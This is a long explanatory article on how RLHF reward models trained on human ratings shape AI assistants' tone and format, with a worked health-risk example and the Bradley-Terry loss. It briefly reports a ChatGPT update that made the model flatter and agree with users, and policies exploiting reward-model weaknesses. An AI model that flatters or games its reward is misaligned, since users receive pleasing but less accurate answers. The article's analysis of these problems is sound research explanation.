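# Reward models trained on human ratings, and how they shape the tone and format of AI assistants

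## What it means to train an assistant on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their responses. Developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its responses higher. The people who judge are called raters, whether a company pays them or they are users pressing a thumbs-up button. OpenAI made RLHF models the default in its commercial service in January 2022, and Google and Anthropic still report training on preference data in 2026.

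Raters react to a response's tone and format as well as its content. If they reliably favour longer or warmer answers, training can teach an assistant used by millions of people to write that way, whether or not the extra length or warmth helps anyone.

### Why a text predictor needs further training

Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in a text from the words before it. This stage, called pretraining, is by far the largest, and it uses an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it answers questions only some of the time. On a web page, the text after a question about migraines may be an answer, but it may also be a second question, a complaint from another sufferer or an advertisement, and a model that predicts well will sometimes produce each of these.

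OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed part of the untruthful and toxic output of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to the fact that it was trained to predict internet text, which is a different task from safely doing what a user wants. Better prediction would not solve the problem, because a model that imitated the web perfectly would also reproduce its errors. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes a subtler problem, which is that a model that predicts what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure.

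Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good responses that people have written to a range of requests. This gets the model to answer a request instead of merely continuing the text. But someone has to write every example, and the examples don't show which of the model's own attempts are better than others.

### Why developers ask people to compare responses

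Developers use human raters because writing a formula for a good response tends to fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote the formula. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't define or demonstrate it.

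Suppose someone whose mother had a serious disease that runs in families asks an assistant how likely they are to get it, and the accurate figure is one in five. Response A starts with that figure, stated bluntly, and ends soon after. Response B starts with a sympathetic sentence, explains that a family history does not settle whether they will get the disease, and suggests seeing a doctor about a test and noting which relatives fell ill and at what age. Most raters pick Response B, although it never gives the figure.

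A formula that ranks these two responses correctly would need to assign weights to fright, usefulness, candour and the missing number, and those weights would change with the next question. A rater can choose between the responses in a minute without setting any weights. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found them easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* similarly recommends pairs of preferred and rejected responses for subjective preferences that labels or supervised fine-tuning alone capture poorly.

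### The three steps

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a reinforcement learning term that means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the rule is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Given the question about the disease, the model might produce a response like A four times in ten, one like B three times in ten, and something else the rest of the time. RLHF changes those proportions, usually starting from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

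Developers begin by collecting ratings. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred.

The next step is to train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until, across many thousands of preference pairs, the response that raters preferred tends to get the higher number. The model can then score responses that no person has seen, so people don't have to supply every reward. Christiano and colleagues judged that doing so would be prohibitively expensive for a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

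In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the reward model has learned the raters' preference in the health case, the policy will produce more responses like B and fewer like A.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) describes repeating the cycle with new ratings of the improved policy's responses. In the 2017 experiments, gathering new comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Such weaknesses are hard to avoid because the policy is trained on the reward model's predictions of what raters would choose rather than on the raters' own judgments.

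RLHF is a small part of the total training effort. OpenAI said that RLHF for its 2022 models took under 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had. On that view, a model that could state the one-in-five figure before RLHF can still state it afterwards, but RLHF changes how often it does so and in what words.

### What the assistant learns from the choice

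The health comparison records only that the rater preferred B. B is kinder and longer than A, gives the person something to do, and leaves out the number. The assistant might learn from this to be kind, to be vague, or both.

Which of these the reward model learns depends largely on the other comparisons in the dataset. Suppose a response C is as gentle as B but also includes the statistic. If raters prefer C to B, the reward model can learn to reward the kindness and penalize the omission. If responses like C rarely appear, kindness and vagueness occur together in the data, and the reward model can't separate them using the ratings. The raters may not be able to separate them either. When someone picks B for its practical advice, that choice also counts in favor of leaving out the statistic, even though the rater didn't intend it to.

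Tone is how a response sounds, for example warm or cold, confident or hedged, reassuring or alarming. Format is how it is laid out, including its length, headings, lists, bold text and emoji. Some choices of tone and format don't affect the substance of a response, such as adding a smiling emoji to an explanation of inherited risk.

Often, though, tone and format carry content. "You will probably be fine" is reassuring, but it is also a claim about probability, and in the health case it is true, because the chance is four in five. A hedge may be a verbal habit or an honest report of uncertainty. A numbered list can be padding, or it can help a frightened reader follow the steps. Length is the hardest to separate from content, because a longer answer has room for more information. When OpenAI controlled for length in its 2020 summarisation work, raters' preference for its model's summaries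 over human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. Raters were therefore rewarding length, but most of the model's advantage remained after the adjustment.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

The 2017 work that set the pattern used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips of a robot or game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Raters typically took three to five seconds per pair. From about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no obvious formula. People had judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

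The ambiguity in the health example appeared almost as soon as human ratings were used to train language models. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons in which raters chose the best of four summaries. They told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying. The model became what they called a "smart copier". Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people.

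The model's copying had a benefit, because copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the news summaries and found 29 accurate, against 6 of 30 from the same model before fine-tuning. But the raters also strongly preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the article, to the human-written summaries, and the researchers thought the raters were wrong about that. They attributed the preference to raters wanting to work fast, since a person can quickly check whether a summary copies its source. So the ratings had rewarded both accuracy and copying, an easy sign of accuracy, and the model learned both.

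OpenAI's summarisation project of 2020 put more effort into the quality of the ratings, and in 2022 the company applied the method to general requests from its customers, producing InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that raters preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The training improved content as well as manner. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

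Ouyang and colleagues also listed the model's remaining faults, including "long hedging answers to simple questions". The procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, in this case mostly the contractors who did the rating and the researchers who instructed them. Ouyang and colleagues did not present those preferences as human values in general.

### Human ratings among other signals in 2026

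Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI described its mixture in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update had made ChatGPT noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree with its users. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning on a set of reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit OpenAI's Model Spec (a written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

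Developers can answer such questions without a human rater in several ways. A program can check a sum against the known result or run a piece of code. A rubric lists the criteria for a good response, and a grader scores the response on each. Written principles set out more general aims. An AI judge is a language model that grades responses, with or without a rubric, far faster and more cheaply than a person.

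Anthropic says it uses both written principles and human preferences to improve its models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document on the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and describes it as a crucial part of training. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report that accompanied their release, describes post-training aimed at the constitution's values and, separately, crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection".

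Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material used for reinforcement learning. That term could mean preferences from people or from other models. The company also says it may train on chats that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons.

Google is more explicit than Anthropic about its use of human preferences. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" as one ingredient of post-training, along with instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same list. Neither company's training summary gives the weight of human preferences or mentions rubrics or AI judges, so an outsider cannot work out from these disclosures how much of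 Claude's or Gemini's manner comes from raters.

The health question suggests that raters probably still matter most for judging tone and format. An automatic check could confirm that one in five is the right figure, which would help response A. The same check might find nothing wrong with B, which contains no figure. A rubric that separately scored stating the risk and saying what to do next would catch what each response leaves out. It is harder to check whether B's opening sentence is kind or cloying, because there is no reference answer to compare it with. A program can count the words and bullet points, but it cannot determine how many this reader wanted. An AI judge can give an opinion, but its standard has to come from written principles or human ratings.

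## Collecting the ratings

Before a rater compares two responses, the developer chooses the prompt, the responses, the question to ask and the rater. Each choice affects what the rater's preference means, and companies publish little about how they make these choices. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, calls this "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor to collect ratings costs about $500,000, typically with six weeks of weekly deliveries.

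Two projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and NVIDIA's HelpSteer, have published enough detail to compare. HelpSteer is a series of datasets that the chip company releases for anyone to train on. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 preference pairs. Its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), had 9,125, all in English.

### Prompts and responses

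The prompts determine which situations the reward model learns about. Requests from real users are useful because the assistant will face similar ones later. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from OpenAI's customers. Contractors wrote the rest, because the existing model didn't follow instructions and few people had been sending it any. The customers were unrepresentative of people in general, since they came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled one of them by topic and complexity to get a range of harder requests.

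Developers also decide which requests to leave out. Wang and colleagues told raters to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Raters would probably have skipped the question about the inherited disease too. The rule makes sense because most raters can't judge medical advice, and a bad answer could hurt someone. But a reward model trained on this data then has to score replies to frightened patients using what it learned from other requests, such as essays and history questions.

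Developers must next choose which models' responses to show raters. Lambert recommends using responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because each model has its own habits and the ratings should cover the habits that training will affect. Ouyang and colleagues mostly did this, using responses from their supervised fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and took the two responses in each pair from different models.

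Responses from a single model are more relevant but harder to tell apart. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model, versus about 80% when comparing a weaker model's summary with one written by a person.

Preferences from any source are relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen response may only be the less wrong of the two. For example, if neither response mentions the one-in-five risk, the chosen one will omit it too.

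### Choosing, scoring and giving reasons

A rater can compare responses or score each one separately. Separate scores can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison does not show, but they only work if raters agree on what a 5 means. Lambert reports that developers usually train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information.

Ouyang and colleagues had raters score each response from 1 to 7 and then rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking is efficient because ranking *n* responses gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. But those 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 separate judgements, since they all come from one person's ordering of the same nine responses.

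Raters can also grade how much better the preferred response is. Wang and colleagues used six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option to reject both. Raters hired through the vendor Scale AI mostly reported clear preferences, while those hired through another vendor, Translated, tended to report little or no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, in which case the grades partly reflect the vendor, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier and produced responses closer in quality.

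Raters can give one overall verdict or separate marks for different qualities. An overall verdict lets the rater weigh those qualities together, which nobody knows how to do with a formula, but it doesn't record the reasons. Separate marks record some of the reasons, but they take longer, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

Ouyang and colleagues added yes-or-no boxes for faults such as invented facts, harmful advice and failure to follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues used five scales: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Neither form had a separate rating for warmth. A HelpSteer3 rater who chose a response for its sympathetic opening could record that reason only in the written explanations.

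### Who rates

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The researchers kept the team small so that they could answer the contractors' questions and settle difficult cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

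HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of responses in languages other than English had to be fluent in those languages. Specialists like these can catch errors that others miss, but their advantage in judging tone is less obvious. A genetic counsellor would notice at once that Response B lacks a figure, but someone whose own mother had the disease may be a better judge of whether Response A is too blunt to take in.

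Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their paid raters had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Having that person rate the answers would remove the guesswork, but Lambert notes a worry that people may favour answers that agree with them.

### Disagreement and ties

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Where they measured agreement, two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

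An agreement rate of about 73% can arise in different ways. If all raters share one standard and each misapplies it at random 16% of the time, two of them will agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). The rate will be about the same if everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and taste splits the raters evenly on the rest (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5). More raters would fix the problem in the first case, because random errors cancel out, but in the second there is no common standard on the disputed pairs for the average to recover.

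In OpenAI's summarisation data, the majority verdict of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every pair of summaries, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. A majority vote can't correct a bias that all three raters share, such as liking bullet points too much.

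Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair. They kept the three that agreed most closely and averaged them, or dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five raters gave the health pair +3, +2, +2, −2 and −2, with positive numbers favouring B. The filter keeps the first three ratings and discards the other two, which may have come from people who objected to the missing figure, so the pair goes into the dataset as "B is better".

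Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 and 0.88 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements most. These figures exclude the outlying ratings and the most contested pairs, which the filter had already removed, so comparing them with InstructGPT's 73% can't show that the newer raters agreed more.

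Researchers also need a rule for ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties when training the reward model. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option and told raters who saw no difference to lean slightly towards the shorter response. If a pair's ratings still averaged zero, they published the pair but didn't train on it.

Ties are common when people can choose them. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 of these votes in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* and found that 17% were ties and 15% rejected both responses.

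Forcing raters to choose yields some information from every pair, including faint preferences, but when the content is equal, raters have to choose based on something trivial. Allowing ties and then discarding them causes a different distortion. If two responses differ only by an emoji and 80 of 100 raters call them a tie, that is good evidence that the emoji hardly matters. But once the developer drops the ties, only the ratings from the 20 people who had a preference remain. Fradkin and colleagues kept the ties in their analysis and counted each as half a win for both sides.

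### Written rules on tone and format

While collecting InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Their paper reproduces an excerpt from the evaluation instructions, which includes brief rules on manner. Raters should favour clear language, mark down long or rambling answers, and expect kindness and respect towards other people. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

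One of the instructions to raters seems to have backfired. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions with a fairly clear answer. In their account, raters rewarded hedged answers, and the reward model learned that preference.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines, published in full in 2025, are much more specific about format. Raters should generally prefer a response that is easier to read because it uses paragraphs, lists and tables appropriately. A response earns the grade "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other response contains a major mistake, and it can also earn that grade for "major differences in readability and formatting". Correctness ranks above clarity, but a rater who followed these rules could still give layout a lot of weight.

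Under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Irrelevant padding counts against clarity, and missing information counts against correctness. Yet when Wang and colleagues searched for keywords in the short reasons raters wrote, 31% of the reasons contained words about length or detail, compared with 49% for correctness and 50% for clarity or structure. This suggests that raters were thinking about length, though it doesn't prove they ignored the rule, since "detailed" may be praise for a complete answer. The guidelines have no rule on warmth, so raters had to use their own taste.

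### What raters notice in a few minutes

A rater can see within seconds that a response has headings or opens with sympathy, but checking a fact takes longer. If Response A gave the risk as one in eight instead of one in five, its wording would be just as confident. To catch the error, a rater would have to search for the disease, find the risk for someone with one affected parent, and make sure the figure applied to the person asking. Wang and colleagues allowed raters to use search engines but banned AI tools. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked.

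The flaw in Response B is even easier to miss, because every sentence in it may be true and the rater has to think of what was left out. B also benefits from its opening. Lambert lists "prefix bias", the outsized influence of a response's first words, among the known problems in preference data.

The Arena votes give a rough measure of how much accuracy and style each affect raters' choices. Fradkin and colleagues estimated both effects after having an AI model score each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most overall. A voter with average tastes would pick a response scoring 7 over an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time. Smaller errors had less effect, and a perfect response would beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time.

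These estimates depend on the AI judge. If it marked some correct answers as wrong, accuracy would appear to matter less to voters than it does. A second AI judge placed about a fifth of responses in a different band (low, middle or high). Arena voters are also volunteers who ask their own questions and have no guidelines. Paid raters with a search engine and a checklist may do better.

### What the average hides

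Developers usually pool ratings from many people and train one reward model on them. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested how well a pooled ranking of AI models represents individuals. They studied the 115 Chatbot Arena users, out of 13,383 in the dataset, who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models for each user and compared each personal ranking with the pooled one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

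The result depended heavily on how they computed the rankings. With Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts a model's rating after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. With the Bradley-Terry model, which fits scores to all the votes at once and is the usual basis for reward models, the average was only 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

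That conclusion is too strong for the data. Twenty models form 190 possible pairs, and these users submitted an average of 59 queries each, so each user saw a given model only about six times. With so few votes, even someone whose taste matched the average exactly could get a scrambled ranking. The result also depends heavily on the method, since the same votes produced both 0.43 and 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues instead take this gap as a sign that Elo smooths away real individual differences.

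Some of the differences do seem real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted the ratings of 18 held-out users from the topics and writing style of their questions. The error was 35% lower for Elo, and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry, than if they had assumed everyone was average.

The much larger Arena analysis by Fradkin and colleagues supports the same point for format. For a voter with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the version without the table. Users disagree more strongly about emoji. The average preference is close to zero, but 46% of users dislike them and many others like them a good deal. Fradkin and colleagues did not track individuals from vote to vote, so some of these differences may come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

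For the health question, suppose that 60 of 100 raters choose B because they would want comfort and 40 choose A because they would want the number. The pooled data shows a 60% preference for B, as it would if all 100 raters had been nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards B. An assistant trained on this data may give the gentle answer to everyone, including the people who wanted the number.

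### A rating form for the health question

On a form that kept more of this information, the rater might see the question about the disease and both responses, then answer questions 1 to 4 for each response before comparing them.

1. Does it answer the question the person asked? (Yes / partly / no)
2. Are its factual claims correct? (Checked and correct / checked and wrong / did not check)
3. Does it leave out anything the person needs? (No / yes, namely …)
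4. For this person, is the tone too cold, about right or too soothing? Is there too little text and formatting, about the right amount or too much?
5. Which response serves this person better, and by how much? (Much / somewhat / slightly / no difference / both unacceptable)
6. What decided it? (One sentence)

Raters can choose "Did not check" because a blank box for errors could mean either that they found none or that they never looked. Question 4 has a middle option because a scale from "cold" to "warm" encourages raters to treat more warmth as better.

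The wording of question 5 matters most, since the reward model learns from that answer. Small changes could reverse the result:

| Wording of the comparison | What it mainly measures | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Which response would you rather receive? | The rater's own comfort | B |
| Which response better answers the question? | Whether the risk is stated | A |
| Which response would upset the person less? | Reassurance | B |
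| Which response leaves the person better informed about their risk? | Accuracy and completeness | A |
| Which response is more helpful? | Each rater's own balance of these | Uncertain |

InstructGPT's test for borderline cases is close to the wording in the top row. The HelpSteer3 guidelines exclude medical questions, but would otherwise probably favour A, because they rank correctness and completeness above clarity and include a box for missing key information. The same two responses could therefore count as a win for B in one dataset and for A in another.

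The winners in the table are guesses, because there is little research on this. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect ratings, and Lambert still describes interface design as more art than science. The order of the questions may also matter. A rater who has just written "the actual risk" under question 3 is more likely to mark B down for the omission than one who gives an overall verdict first.

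Better wording cannot make up for a missing option, though. A rater who sees only A and B must choose between the figure and the kindness. Response C, which has both, would probably win under most of these wordings.

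## Training the reward model

A reward model gives each response a single score, so training it on raters' choices combines tone and accuracy in that score. A kinder tone can then offset an error.

### A language model that outputs one number

A language model turns text into a list of several thousand numbers. Its output layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. To build a reward model, developers usually replace this layer with a much smaller one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They feed in a prompt and a response, and the sum computed at the last token is the response's score.

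Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that could already follow instructions. Scoring a response with the reward model takes about as much computation as generating one token.

The starting model affects which mistakes the reward model can catch. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times their size.

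### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual rule for fitting the scores to the ratings comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

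The logistic function, σ, turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign means that smaller is better. Each pair then contributes the following amount, its loss:

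loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training also makes larger corrections where the model is wrong, because the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(gap) as the gap widens. That rate is 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a gentle answer to the question about the inherited disease over a blunt one. If the reward model scores the gentle answer *d* higher, the average loss is −0.7 log σ(*d*) − 0.3 log σ(−*d*). Its slope is σ(*d*) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = 0.7, which gives *d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *d* = 0 and 0.95 at *d* = 3. The loss is higher at *d* = 3 than at *d* = 0 because a gap of 3 implies that almost all raters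 prefer the gentle answer, when only 70% do.

Most real pairs have only a few ratings, often just one. For a pair with one rating, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores grows. The gap ends up near 0.85 only if the model treats similar pairs alike and raters made the opposite choice in 30% of them. Going through the data repeatedly lets the model memorise individual choices instead, so developers have usually stopped after one pass. That may be too cautious, since eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had two passes.

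The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the ratings as well as 100.85 and 100. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, gives the general rule that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, all the scores for one prompt could shift by the same amount without changing the loss. If a reply to a frightened patient scores 2 and an essay scores 5, the essay isn't necessarily better. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the responses.

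### The price of tone in accuracy

Now suppose every answer to the health question includes a figure. The figure is one in five in the accurate answers and one in eight in the inaccurate ones, and either kind of answer can be gentle or blunt. When both answers are accurate, raters prefer the gentle one 70% of the time, so gentleness has a weight of 0.85. When both are blunt, raters prefer the accurate one only 60% of the time, because they often miss the error, so accuracy has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

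If the two effects add, and the blunt inaccurate answer scores 0, the scores are:

| | Inaccurate | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 0.41 |
| Gentle | 0.85 | 1.25 |

The gentle inaccurate answer scores 0.44 higher than the blunt accurate one, so the model predicts that raters would prefer it about 61% of the time. The prediction comes entirely from raters' choices in other comparisons, because no rater compared these two answers.

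The answer that is both gentle and accurate still scores highest, so an assistant that can write it gains nothing by giving a wrong figure. The trade-off matters when the assistant doesn't know the figure, or when stating it makes any answer sound less gentle.

Accuracy may have a low weight because few raters notice the error, even if they all care about accuracy. If one rater in five notices the wrong figure and rejects the answer containing it, and the others choose at random, the accurate answer wins 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If two in five noticed, it would win 70% of the time, and accuracy would weigh as much as gentleness.

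Raters can split almost evenly because two responses are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and notes that the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward. Xing proves that more ratings of the same kind can't separate the two cases, because the same choices are compatible with many combinations of what raters value, how closely they look and what they favour by default. A consistent preference for a familiar format also fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal it.

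Fradkin and colleagues' estimates from Arena votes allow a similar calculation, because their model adds up the effects of accuracy and style. To the average voter, an extra standard deviation of length was worth slightly more than an increase in accuracy score from 7 to a perfect 10. A response that scored 7 for accuracy but was one standard deviation longer would therefore beat one that scored 10 about 53% of the time, other things being equal.

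### When the effects don't add

The 61% prediction depends on additivity, the assumption that an error lowers the score of a gentle answer as much as that of a blunt one. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) builds this assumption into its reward model, which scores several features of each response and fits one weight per feature. A neural network can learn that an error matters more in one tone than in another, but only from ratings that show this difference. If the dataset has no inaccurate gentle answers, the ratings don't determine how the network will score them.

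Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a response's tone affects how well raters judge its accuracy. They instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with the errors they found themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses, so accuracy in effect counted for less when a response sounded confident.

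Raters might also miss errors more often in gentle answers. If they preferred the accurate one of two gentle answers only 52% of the time, an error would lower a gentle answer's score by just 0.08, and the gentle inaccurate answer would beat the blunt accurate one 68% of the time. Or raters might find a wrong figure more jarring in a sympathetic reply. If they preferred the accurate one of two gentle answers 75% of the time, the gentle inaccurate answer would beat the blunt accurate one only 44% of the time. Developers can find out by having raters compare the gentle inaccurate answer with the blunt accurate one directly.

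Tone can also matter more than its overall correlation with raters' choices suggests, because its effect can depend on other factors, such as the topic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between raters' choices and positive sentiment (0.017) or polite wording (−0.007), but it argues that features this weak on their own can improve predictions when combined with others. For example, raters might prefer warmer answers to health questions and less warm answers to coding questions, leaving an average effect near zero.

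Even a flexible reward model gives each response one score, and sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Xing describes three responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because raters notice that difference more easily. Scores that fit the results for A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 92% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet if raters see each pair equally often, the fitted model ranks B above A because B wins 128 of every 200 comparisons and A wins only 120. Xing found more of this circular inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena than sampling noise would produce.

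### Training on scores instead of choices

Developers can also train a reward model on ratings of individual responses. Raters might score helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the model learns to predict that number by regression, with squared error as its loss. Its scores have the same meaning for every prompt, with 4 standing for a perfectly helpful response.

Few datasets allow a fair comparison of regression and Bradley-Terry reward models, because most contain only one kind of rating. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had raters score two responses and then choose between them, and trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting model. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known answers, the model trained by regression on helpfulness scored 93.0%, and the one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5%.

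The ordinary loss ignores how strongly raters preferred the winning response. When the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better), the Bradley-Terry result rose to 92.7%. They concluded that the choice of method matters little if training uses all the information in the ratings. The remaining gap of 0.3 points could be due to chance. Training on scores first and preferences second gave 93.7%, and further adjusting the model's parameters raised this to 94.1%, the top result on the benchmark's public leaderboard in October 2024.

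The training method could still affect tone. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. If Response A and Response B both earned a 3, a regression model would learn no difference between them. A preference-trained model would learn from whatever made raters prefer one, which might be the missing statistic or the sympathetic opening.

Some reward models write out a verdict instead of producing a score directly. In the same tests, the best of these reached 90.0%. By contrast, *RRC* (2026), which used a smaller starting model, found that written verdicts ranked responses better, but that converting them into scores for reinforcement learning lost much of the advantage. Reward models that output a single number are still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, uses one with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B,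 and adds a length penalty.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

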